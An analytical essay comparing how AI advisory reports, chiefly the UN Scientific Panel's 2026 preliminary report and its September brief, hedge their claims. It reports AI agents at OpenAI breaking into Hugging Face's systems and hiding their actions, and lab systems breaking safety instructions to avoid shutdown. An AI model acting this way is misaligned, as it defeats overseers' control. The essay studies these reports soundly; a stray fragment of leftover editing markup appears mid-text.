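Some contributors are known for doubting dramatic forecasts about AI. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, was one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, also at Princeton, was a senior adviser. Other senior advisers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have warned that AI could threaten humanity. A text that they would all put their names to probably can't lean too far towards either view.

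Some passages are what one would expect from sceptics, such as the repeated warnings of an "evaluation gap", meaning that AI systems often do better in tests than in practical work. But many researchers who worry about AI also accept that the gap exists, and the report does not say who wrote which section. Kapoor and Narayanan held the same roles in the 2025 edition, so their presence can't explain what changed in 2026.

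The writers' names are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because a writer who lost an argument over how to qualify a claim could accept the result or leave the project, but had no right to add a note of dissent.

The contributors' public remarks are mostly about the findings. In China Daily, Clare urged policymakers to try to understand a "potentially quite wild situation". In the foreword, Bengio wrote that working with so many experts had left him hopeful. His comment on the United States is unusual because it describes what one reviewer did, but it doesn't reveal what American officials asked for or whether the writers agreed.

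## The UN Panel's first report: agreement among 40 experts

All 40 members of the UN Panel are authors on its first report, and they had to reach agreement among themselves. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel, but neither he nor any other member has the final say that he has over the International AI Safety Report. Governments have no right to comment on drafts or approve the text. If political pressure were the main reason hedges get removed, the UN Panel's report should have kept more of its hedges than any other report.

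### A resolution with no rule for wording

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets three-year terms for Panel members, who serve in a personal capacity and don't represent a government or employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may add thematic briefs when they see a need.

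The resolution contains no rule on how the 40 experts should settle the wording of a sentence, and it does not mention votes, consensus, outside review or dissent notes. Tony Oweke, who took part in the negotiations on behalf of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write its procedures themselves, whereas the climate panel's procedures are decided by a plenary of all the governments.

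UN officials do not review the findings, but governments kept some indirect influence. They could nominate candidates, although the Secretary-General drew up the list from more than 2,600 applications. The co-chairs also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. In its 2027–28 session, the Assembly may decide whether the panel continues on its present terms, so members who want it to survive have some reason to avoid antagonizing most governments. No published evidence shows that this affected any sentence in the report. But the members write in the preliminary report that they stand ready to take on new tasks "as set by Member States", which is surprising for an independent body.

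### The designs that governments turned down

The first draft of the resolution, from March 2025, had two tiers. Twenty experts appointed by the Secretary-General would have overseen all the reports, and a second committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly, would have contributed to them, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The May draft merged the two into one panel of 40. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* reports that a separate committee would have appointed the panel's members, and that governments would have chosen half of that committee. By June the negotiators had dropped this appointment process and added the word "non-prescriptive", an addition that CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel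 on AI* lists among the main changes.

The Oxford proposal would have given governments much more power over the text. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government should write the annual report by consensus. Forty member states would have sat on a council that could amend the report, and any of them could have added a dissenting footnote.

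The experts' text would have stood unless 27 of the 40 states voted to change it, so a few governments with a shared interest could not have removed a hedge, although a large bloc could have. In a climate summary, by contrast, a single delegation can hold up a sentence. States could have added footnotes, as could advisory councils of companies and civil society groups if their members were unanimous, but the individual scientists who wrote the report could not.

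Morse and colleagues also recommended that the experts include "all credible positions" on an issue to show readers how uncertain it was. This rule requires no government involvement, so the General Assembly could have kept it and rejected the council. The final resolution does neither explicitly and leaves the matter to the members.

A 2024 Carnegie Endowment plan by Pouget and colleagues proposed a fast scientific report and a slower one that the UN would write with governments. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* summarises the plan as one in which the scientific work could have fed into the UN's report. The General Assembly instead kept governents out of the drafting and asked for a report every year. The UN Panel therefore resembles the plan's fast scientific body more than its slow political one, and it covers many of the same topics as the International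 AI Safety Report.

According to Oweke, countries disagreed over the panel's independence from governments. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

### Why policy went to a separate body

The same resolution leaves policy to the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting of governments and others that lasts up to two days.

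At the launch of the preliminary report on 1 July 2026, journalists repeatedly asked why it made no recommendations. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the example of the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries, and said that people who had seen it advised the UN Panel to keep science and policy apart.

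A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the climate panel had spent decades describing the science and that this had not worked. Bengio answered that the Dialogue has the political mandate, and that scientists can still argue for policies outside the panel, as he and Ressa do.

The separation removes one motive for slanting a finding, because no minister has to accept a policy along with it. But the authors' own views on policy can still affect which risks they call urgent, since urgency is partly a judgement about how much risk is tolerable.

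### The United States votes no

The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but when it appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American representative calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to its core missions and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

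The panel cannot regulate anything, so this objection fits the Dialogue better, though the Dialogue cannot make binding rules either. The American representative did not complain about how the panel would handle evidence. The vote also gave the United States no control over the text. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel in their personal capacity.

The British representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and then to publish those procedures. In the preliminary report, the members describe the result of their deliberations but not how they settled disputes.

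### Forty authors and six weeks

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, and Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. It includes evidence from as late as May. On 19 June Bengio and Ressa met the General Assembly, where, Bengio said, governments asked many questions about the concentration of power and the gap between rich and poor countries. The report covers both subjects at length, but members from 37 countries would probably have done so without prompting, and nobody has said whether the text could still be changed at the time of the meeting.

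The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had announced an "inaugural annual report" for July but published a "preliminary" one. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue in May 2027. The label "preliminary" is an honest hedge on the whole document, but it doesn't help readers decide which of the several hundred claims are uncertain.

The text shows signs of haste. Two chapters define the "liar's dividend" (the advantage a wrongdoer gains because deepfakes make real evidence easier to deny) in nearly the same words, and both report that further training made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The governance chapter refers readers to the wrong section for the problems of measuring AI. Small groups presumably drafted the chapters in parallel, and somebody combined them at the end. If so, it is unlikely that all 40 members weighed every sentence.

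### "Broad consensus" and the floor of concern

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims only a "broad consensus", under which no member has to endorse every point. In the same disclaimer, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

Ressa went further at the launch, telling journalists that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on". She argued that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they move towards the centre rather than towards the most alarming claim. The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, she said, and everything in the report had passed that test.

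The centre of the members' views can differ from the minimum they all accept. If each member rated the danger from AI agents from 1 to 10, the minimum would be the rating of the least worried member, perhaps 2, while the centre might be 6. If the report settled on 6, many members would think it too alarming and see it as closer to a maximum.

The disclaimer fits better with the text being the centre of the members' views than a minimum they all accept. The text would be a minimum only if every member could strike out any claim they thought went too far, and the members expressly did not require agreement on every point. Ressa may have been speaking loosely at the press conference, but her version is more reassuring for a minister because it implies that the real situation is at least as serious as described.

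If Ressa is right, we should expect cautious wording throughout the report, with the weaker version of a claim used wherever members disagreed. We should expect the same for claims about the benefits of AI, since members who doubted those claims could also have refused to agree to them.

### Where the text is cautious

The best support for Ressa is a list of seven areas in which the UN Panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They are:

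- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- the effect of AI on jobs
- malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-State actors
- the environmental costs of AI
- its global supply chain
- whether the existing instruments for governing AI work
- how individual use of AI affects culture, autonomy and society as a whole.

Several entries explain why evidence is missing, which can help officials decide what research to fund. On the environment, for example, nobody has standardised how to measure and report energy and water use. On society, studies measure effects at single points in time, so they don't show how those effects build up.

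In the economics chapter, the members warn that some companies may be blaming AI for lay-offs it did not cause. They report forecasts that differ by a factor of ten, along with a survey in which economists, AI researchers and others estimated future productivity growth. According to a footnote, most of the disagreement was between people who assumed the same amount of AI progress but differed on how labour markets would absorb it.

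At the launch, Bengio offered a different explanation, that economists typically reach different conclusions because they expect AI to develop differently in the coming years. A labour minister should watch how firms and workers adapt if the footnote is right, or the AI models themselves if Bengio is. Both explanations may be true, for different groups of economists, but the footnote's is supported by a study.

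Few officials will see the *Preliminary Report*'s list of gaps, which appears only in the full text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's page for the report offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French.

### Where it is firm

Other passages are hard to read as a minimum. The UN Panel concludes its section on AI agents by calling them "a step change that demands action". It then says there is "a need" for closer work with the operators of critical infrastructure, better standards, and measurable human oversight. Elsewhere the Panel writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it.

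The members could defend "demands action" as describing a need without choosing a law to meet it, since the phrase commits nobody to anything in particular. That defence is weaker for the rest, which most readers would call recommendations. Whether a risk demands action also depends on how much risk a society accepts and what else it could do with the money, and the members state neither.

The firm passages sometimes conflict with the list of gaps. The members write at the end of one chapter that "most instruments needed already exist", but in the list they call the evidence that such instruments work "thin". Without better evidence, it is hard to see how they know these are the instruments needed.

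The Panel's first report also states, without any condition, that the field is moving from today's models towards networks of agents and, "ultimately, self-improving systems". Bengio, one of the most prominent people to worry about this scenario, was more cautious at the launch. He called AI that improves itself "just one plausible scenario" and said he was agnostic about when it might come.

The report treats loss of control similarly. The members write that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight methods cannot manage it. They leave out that some experts consider the scenario implausible, which the International AI Safety Report had stated in its main text five months earlier. This is a serious omission because the UN Panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus.

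In some cases the same claim appears at two strengths:

| Subject | Firmer version | More cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | There are documented cases of deepfakes heavily influencing elections | Some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent cases, and others contest this |
| Deaths | Flattering chatbots are linked to severe mental health incidents, including "documented deaths" | Court cases allege that chatbots' failure to respond properly to suicidal users led to deaths |
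| New kinds of job | Over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945 | Roughly 60 per cent of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 |
| Materials research | Automated laboratories discover materials over ten times faster | They produce over ten times as much data |

The executive summary contains the firmer versions of the last three. Two of them make AI sound more beneficial, so the firmer wording does not always make AI sound more alarming. On jobs, the summary generalizes a fact about one country to jobs in general. On materials, it equates more data with more discoveries, although a laboratory can produce ten times the data and discover nothing.

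The summary is sometimes more precise than the chapters. It specifies that the AI systems that broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down did so "in laboratory settings". A later chapter presents such behaviour as evidence that deception is "increasingly observed in practice", without mentioning that it occurred in laboratories.

Ressa's account therefore describes the economics chapter fairly well but much of the rest of the report poorly, most likely because the panel lacked time. If 40 people had negotiated each sentence down to what the least convinced member would accept, someone would have noticed that the elections claim was contested fifteen pages later.

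### Young workers in America and Denmark

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the difference between the findings of two 2025 studies as "evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments". One study found that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms. The other found effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages in Denmark.

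As the report describes them, the two studies do not show this, though it may well be true. American employers can generally dismiss workers more easily than European ones, for instance, and AI might eliminate more jobs where firing is cheap.

The American figure covers only young people in exposed occupations. The report gives no age group for the Danish result but elsewhere calls it "macroeconomic", which suggests a much wider population. If so, both findings could be true of the same country. Suppose young workers in exposed occupations make up 3 per cent of a workforce. If their employment falls by 15 per cent and nobody else's changes, total employment falls by less than half a per cent, which a study of the whole labour market could describe as near zero.

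Bengio gave a similar summary at the launch, telling journalists that the effect was more pronounced among young people but still small, and that it did not seem to make much difference to the labour market overall. If the overall effect is small in the United States as well, much of the contrast with Denmark disappears. But he added that the effect appears in some countries and not in others.

A relative decline could mean that employment in the exposed jobs fell, or only that it grew more slowly than in the comparison group. The report doesn't specify that group or the period that either study covers. Bengio said that labour studies take a year or two, during which AI keeps improving. If the Danish study covers an earlier period than the American one, that alone could explain why their results differ.

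The United States and Denmark differ in their institutions, but also in their industries, how quickly firms adopted AI and how the economy was doing at the time, so even two perfectly matched studies could not show which difference mattered. A better test would measure the same age group in the same occupations across a dozen countries, some with strong job protection and some without.

The phrase "can produce" is modest, and a difference between two countries is at least weak evidence for it. The second passage is harder to defend. There the members call the early evidence "institution-dependent", as though someone had established the cause, and they list the two results under productivity, which neither figure measures. In the list of gaps, they then write that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of AI's effects on jobs. That last statement is the accurate one, and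 the members needed only to report the two results together and say that nobody yet knows why they differ.

This firming is unusual because it supports the idea that outcomes depend on what governments do, rather than making AI sound more or less dangerous. The 40 experts were writing for governments, so they could all comfortably accept that idea and had little reason to check it.

### No confidence scale and no named dissent

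The body of the preliminary report contains no calibrated language. It uses words such as "likely", "may" and "potentially" without defining them, and it doesn't grade the strength of the evidence for any finding. In effect, it only separates subjects on its list of gaps from all the others. It presents a claim that rests on one survey from 2024 in the same way as one that rests on dozens of trials.

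Grading several hundred claims in six weeks would have been difficult, and the climate panel's experience shows that authors can apply a scale badly. The members could still have graded the 20 or so claims in the executive summary, which is the part most governments will read.

The body of the report doesn't name any dissenting members either, and it describes disagreements without names or numbers, as in "some forecasters expect". The members' disclaimer suggests that they don't agree on everything, but readers can't find out which points are disputed. The disclaimer therefore casts a little doubt on every sentence, including the well-supported ones, when the members could have marked the specific claims they disputed.

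Morse and colleagues' norm of including all credible positions would have dealt with this without naming anyone. An unnamed minority view may even be better for members who would rather not contradict a colleague or their own government in public.

### Military uses and biological weapons

The resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain, and the limit grew stricter during the negotiations. In early June 2025, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only in describing an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The 24 June draft stated that the resolution did not cover military AI. The 17 July draft extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel", and the General Assembly adopted that wording in August.

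The change matters because scientists could arguably have mentioned military AI under a resolution that did not address it, but they cannot under a limit on their activities. The UN Panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain".

The line between state and non-state use is hard to draw, because an AI system that helps someone modify a virus gives the same help to a terrorist group, a state laboratory or a group that a state secretly funds. The report covers the first and not the second, and it is unclear whether it covers the third. The panel therefore refers only to "non-State actors" in its list of gaps and to "novice private actors" in the summary. When the members write that the extent of the biological risk remains "poorly understood", they mean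 the risk from these actors. They express no view on state programmes, which have more money and expertise. A reader could easily mistake the sentence for a judgement about biological weapons in general.

In the same entry, the members state firmly that "studies show" AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but they cite no study there. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 was more careful, because such studies often test only harmless stand-in tasks. Deploying an agent is a further step and is harder to study.

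The panel applies the exclusion unevenly. It gives two pages to AI that finds flaws in operating systems and web browsers, a skill that any military would want. Presumably the members thought they could cover it because criminals and companies use it too, but by that reasoning they could also have said more about biology.

The report discloses that it excludes military AI, but only near the end of the full text. The executive summary doesn't mention the exclusion and says the report focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. Someone who reads only the summary might conclude that 40 scientists considered autonomous weapons and found them less pressing, when governments had told the scientists not to examine them.

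### A definition without makers

Two weeks after the launch, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised the report's definition of AI. The UN Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that infer from inputs how to generate outputs. Salvaggio compares this with three earlier definitions, two from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and one from the EU's AI Act:

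| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans define them | People design systems to operate with varying autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in their autonomy |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit" | People design systems to operate with varying autonomy |
| UN Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | Systems have varying degrees of autonomy |

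By 2026 the definition no longer mentioned people. Salvaggio considers this attempt at neutrality political, because laws that copy the definition may obscure who is responsible. He also objects to the phrase "learn from experience represented by data", which he says makes an AI product sound like a living thing. He traces the wording to Bengio's concern with AI that acts in ways its designers did not expect, and argues that such warnings advertise the power of the companies' products.

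The last part of Salvaggio's argument is the weakest. Salvaggio infers Bengio's influence from the similarity of the ideas, but the report had 39 other authors. Many researchers with no interest in catastrophic risk also say that machines learn from experience.

The best reply to the rest of the criticism is that a definition has to state what a thing is, and the members discuss responsibility elsewhere, often bluntly. They write that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. One passage begins "AI persuasion is engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself approvingly quotes a sentence attributing harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. At the launch, Bengio said that the technology "is not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under rules and incentives they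 can change.

There is also a scientific reason to drop "human-defined objectives". A model trained on examples and rewards can end up pursuing an objective its developers never specified. A definition that required humans to set every objective would exclude some of the behaviour that most worries the panel.

This justifies leaving out who set the objectives, but not who designed the system, which the EU included. Salvaggio is also right that the UN Panel leaves people out in places other than the definition. For example, it writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment. Companies trained those chatbots on ratings from people who like being told they are right, and the companies profit from longer conversations.

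## The UN Panel's brief of September 2026: a fast judgement on one incident

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised to update its preliminary report with thematic briefs on "developments as they arise". It released the first on 21 September, while world leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly. The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

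The panel worked quickly, publishing its brief exactly two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which Booth (2026) dates to 21 July in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. The members relied on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web summary of the brief.

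The brief appeared as an "advance unedited version". At the UN, this label normally means that editors have not yet corrected a document's language and format. It doesn't show how many of the Panel's 40 members had checked the content.

### A hedge in both directions

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI separates what the incident shows from what might follow. The members conclude that the incident shows greater capability can help misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue something their developers did not intend) find loopholes and hide their actions. They also examine how the same mechanisms could lead to more serious risks in more capable agents, but they give no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In its press release, the panel adds that the brief does not treat this uncertainty "as evidence that these systems will stay controllable".

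An ordinary caveat would have left out that addition. "Nobody knows how likely this is" is accurate, but a busy official can easily take it to mean that nobody has shown it will happen, and conclude that it probably won't. The panel's wording prevents that inference without predicting a disaster.

The addition matters here because people's success in stopping these agents is evidence only about agents with similar abilities. A more capable agent might hide its activity better, and people would then be less likely to notice it in time.

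The same hedge fits any danger nobody can measure, however remote, so a minister could accept it and still not know whether the risk deserves a small research grant or a new law. The brief is slightly more helpful when it reports disagreement. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes a passage in which the panel's members write that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others dismiss these outcomes as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists.

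Tucker and colleagues call this a "presumed neutral position" that serves to justify concern about the models. Their criticism is fair, because the quoted passage omits how many experts are on each side, and readers will probably imagine an even split. But a minister who reads it at least learns that some experts are sceptical.

### Where the press release goes further

In the press release, the panel treats it as an open question whether today's safeguards will hold against agents that can figure out how the safeguards work and get past them. The next sentence reads, "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." This makes a different claim rather than simplifying the first, because if the question is open, the safeguards might still hold. The press contacts are UN staff, so the panel's members may not have written that sentence.

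Journalists repeated the simple version. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, used it as the headline of *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) and left out the two-sided hedge. The UN's own news service did much the same. Its story, carried by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), opens with the panel calling for safeguards to be adapted because current firewalls are "unravelling".

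According to the panel's web page, however, the brief reviews options and makes no recommendations. The news service may have taken the call for action from the press release, in which panel member Qinghua Lu says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

The panel is also inconsistent about which AI systems it means. On the web page, it says that stopping the agents does not demonstrate that humans will keep control of more capable ones. In the body of the press release, it says that stopping them is no assurance that humans can reliably control AI agents "today". The claim about today is arguably better supported, since present-day agents did break into another company, but it concerns a different risk, and a minister would respond to it differently.

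Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, also dropped the hedge. The headline of an October interview, Kommersant's *Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе* (2026), quotes him as saying he does not think AI can destroy humanity by itself. Gill isn't a member of the panel, but a government that hears from both Gill and the panel could reasonably wonder whether the UN considers the question open.

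### Goals of their own, or shortcuts?

The press release gives two explanations of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The "more insidious and grave concern" is that today's training methods can produce agents that have "goals of their own", break safety rules "knowingly" and hide what they have done.

OpenAI has moved towards the second explanation. In a September update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, but now thinks that the models resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This supports the panel's emphasis on misalignment, though not quite its wording. A model that cheats to finish a task it was given has chosen a bad strategy, and would be much easier to correct by setting better tasks than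 a model with a goal of its own.

Tucker and colleagues reject the second explanation. They argue that OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal without legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its norms weakly or not at all, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result and not a failure of the AI system. They want governments to focus on the company's legal liability, and they object that talk of misalignment shifts the blame to the model.

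text's absence of one, so none is used. "Costs" refers to liability costs, which are financial.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The explanations are compatible, because the agents looked for a way around the rules and the company failed to notice. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, the first in late May. The panel also calls liability an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs, but adds that it raises difficult questions about causation and reasonable care. If the panel made a mistake, it was to rank misalignment as the graver concern without making clear that this is more a judgement about the future than a finding about the incident.

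The panel's wording causes a related problem. The panel says in the brief that words such as "goal", "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel then describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward to benefit the group. This is probably the best evidence for "goals of their own", since an agent interested only in its own reward would not behave that way. But it depends partly on taking what the agents wrote as a guide to why they acted, and the panel cautions readers about that in its disclaimer. The press release uses the word "knowingly" but does not include the disclaimer.

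The critics also overstate their case when they write that AI systems are "well-known to categorically not have" intentions. Whether an AI system can have something like an intention depends on what the word means, and people who study the question disagree. The answer may not matter much for policy, because a safeguard that an agent gets around has failed whether or not the agent meant to do so.

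### What a single case can show

One incident can refute a claim that something never happens. The summer's incident greatly weakened the sceptics' argument that AI agents had deceived people and broken rules only in experiments designed to provoke such behaviour.

One incident can't show how often such breaches happen without a count of similar tests that ended without trouble. One breach in 20 comparable tests would be alarming, while one in 20,000 would still be serious but would suggest a rare failure. A single case also can't establish a trend, so it is weak support for the word "unravelling". The panel notes that no organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

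Bengio anticipates part of this objection in the press release by saying that the incident "is not an isolated observation of misaligned goals". In its account, OpenAI describes the incident as the most severe activity of its kind it has identified from its models, which implies that there were others and gives Bengio's statement some support.

Bengio's claim that the conditions for loss of control came together "in a real system, not a laboratory" is only partly right. Hugging Face's systems were real, but the agents were taking part in OpenAI's own cybersecurity training and tests, and the company says a research model it used only internally was mainly responsible. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about the AI products that most people use.

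Tucker and colleagues ask why the panel chose this case first. It was a reasonable choice for studying one failure in depth, because two companies and an outside investigator had published accounts of it, but the most dramatic incident of the year is a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. The published accounts also have gaps. Jackson and Ford found the limits of the investigation more frightening than its details, and any brief that relies on the investigation has the same limits.

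### Firmer and more cautious than in July

The July report contained strong statements on the control of AI agents. One of them, as the news outlet Rudaw quotes it, was that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The wording changed in both directions over the next 12 weeks:

| Subject | Preliminary report, July | Brief and press release, September |
|---|---|---|
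| Evidence that agents break rules | AI systems overrode safety instructions in laboratories | Agents broke into another company's systems |
| Existing controls | Current oversight methods cannot manage the risk | Neither alignment nor technical controls are "known to work perfectly" |
| Likelihood of the worst outcomes | The risk of losing control "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act | No reliable estimate |
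| Experts who doubt the worst outcomes | Not mentioned | Some dismiss them as highly unlikely |

The panel became firmer about what has already happened, for which it had new evidence, and more cautious about what might happen, where it again included the sceptics' views it had left out in July. It may have overcorrected on controls. No safety measure in any industry works perfectly, so the September wording is true, but officials learn very little from it, especially after an incident in which controls plainly failed.

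The definition of loss of control also affects how firm these claims are. The panel says people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. By that standard, the summer's events were arguably a temporary loss of control, and Booth reports that observers described them that way. The incident would not count under the stricter definition in the February edition of the International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A minister who reads both documents could conclude that the danger had grown in seven months, even though part of the difference between them comes from their definitions.

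### Publishing first and editing later

A brief published in December might have been tidier, but leaders would have discussed the incident in September without it. Two days after its release, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. A delay of a few months would have been a real drawback, because the brief's main message is that present safeguards may not suit future agents.

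The visible signs of haste are minor. The web page gives the brief's title in two forms, and the press release repeats one sentence of Lu's statement. Overstatement is a greater concern, because a correction rarely reaches the people who read the first headline. If someone had spent a day comparing the press release with the brief, they would probably have caught the overstatement "unravelling".

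Early publication may also help outsiders study the wording. The panel has promised to post updated versions on the same page and to list the earlier ones below them. If it does, readers can see which hedges the members added or removed after publication, which they can't do for the drafts of the International AI Safety Report. They would still need the comments, or at least a note of the reasons, to know why a sentence changed.

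### The dispute over ties to funders

Four days after the brief came out, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to slant a text, but it isn't evidence that they did.

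Some members' links to the industry were public from the start. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) had named Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft among the members. Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI, and Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. The General Assembly had not adopted the Oxford proposal to exclude experts with such direct ties.

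Panel members' funding is harder for readers to trace than their jobs. Bengio's entry on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists him as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, but does not list who funds its research. In July, Tucker and colleagues had already complained that the preliminary report left open how the panel's independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated".

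The best defence of the panel is that many leading AI researchers have worked for these companies or taken money from people who invested in them, so excluding them all would deprive it of much of its expertise. The brief also does little to favour OpenAI, which it names in its title. But it is hard to know what an investor would want from the brief. Tucker and colleagues think that startling claims about models' abilities "hype the models"; if so, even an alarming brief could help the companies. A donor who also pays for safety research might welcome the attention to misalignment for other reasons. Because the possible motives vary so much, the brief's tone is poor evidence of influence.

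Ahmed's central claim is about ties, not edits, and nobody is known to have traced any wording in the brief to a donor.

In November, *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) raised a related question about Bengio's work with the British government. In April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Bengio's institute, Mila. Bengio also joined the board of a funding programme that supports a LawZero project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but finds no sign that anyone reviews the roles together. This money comes from a government, not from investors in AI companies, and Kahl's argument does not concern the wording of the brief. The UN could have the same gap. Readers would need to know which panel members have received money from investors in OpenAI or Anthropic, and whether those members drafted the passages about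 those companies.

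## How five reports worded the pace of AI progress

A law can take years to pass, and the AI systems it covers may be far more capable by then. Governments therefore want to know how fast AI will improve, and scientists who advise them usually answer by extending a trend. The five main reports published between May 2024 and July 2026 all include such a trend, and four extend it. Their claims are similar enough that readers can compare the hedges from one report to the next.

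### The trends and their hedges

In the table, "kept", "lost", "added" and "made numerical" compare each report with the earlier ones.

| Report | Trend | Wording | Condition | Range or scenarios | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, May 2024 | Computing power for training grows about 4 times a year | "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" | If recent trends continue | Slow to extremely rapid; 40 to 100 times more computing power by the end of 2026 | Some experts think a slowdown "by far most likely", others think extremely rapid progress possible or likely |
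| UK government, January 2025 | The same | "anything from slow to extremely rapid" | Kept | Kept for capabilities, lost for computing power | Kept, but without how likely each side thinks its view is |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | Tasks that AI completes half the time grew from 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year | "similar exponential trends may apply in other domains" | None needed, because the update makes no projection | None | None about the pace |
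| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Tasks that AI completes 80% of the time double in length every 7 months | "progress could slow or plateau" | Kept; added a warning that test tasks are tidier than real work | Kept; added four scenarios | Kept and partly made numerical |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | Task length doubles every 4 to 7 months | "AI agents will soon complete tasks" | Kept | Lost for outcomes, made numerical for the doubling time | Mostly lost |

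The first two reports extended a trend in what goes into AI models, chiefly computing power. According to the UK government's interim report, if recent trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would be trained with 40 to 100 times more computing power than the largest models of 2023, and would use it 3 to 20 times more efficiently. Multiplying the two gives an effective increase of 120 to 2,000 times. A minister could not tell from this range what such a model could do. The report acknowledged that there was no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress.

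In the UK government's January 2025 report, both ranges became single figures. The increase in computing power was now "roughly 100x", the top of the earlier range, although fourfold annual growth gives only 64 times over three years. The efficiency gain became about 27 times, above the top of the earlier range. The writers did mark the efficiency estimate as more uncertain than the others, and they added that the growth in computing power was more likely to become infeasible after the 2020s.

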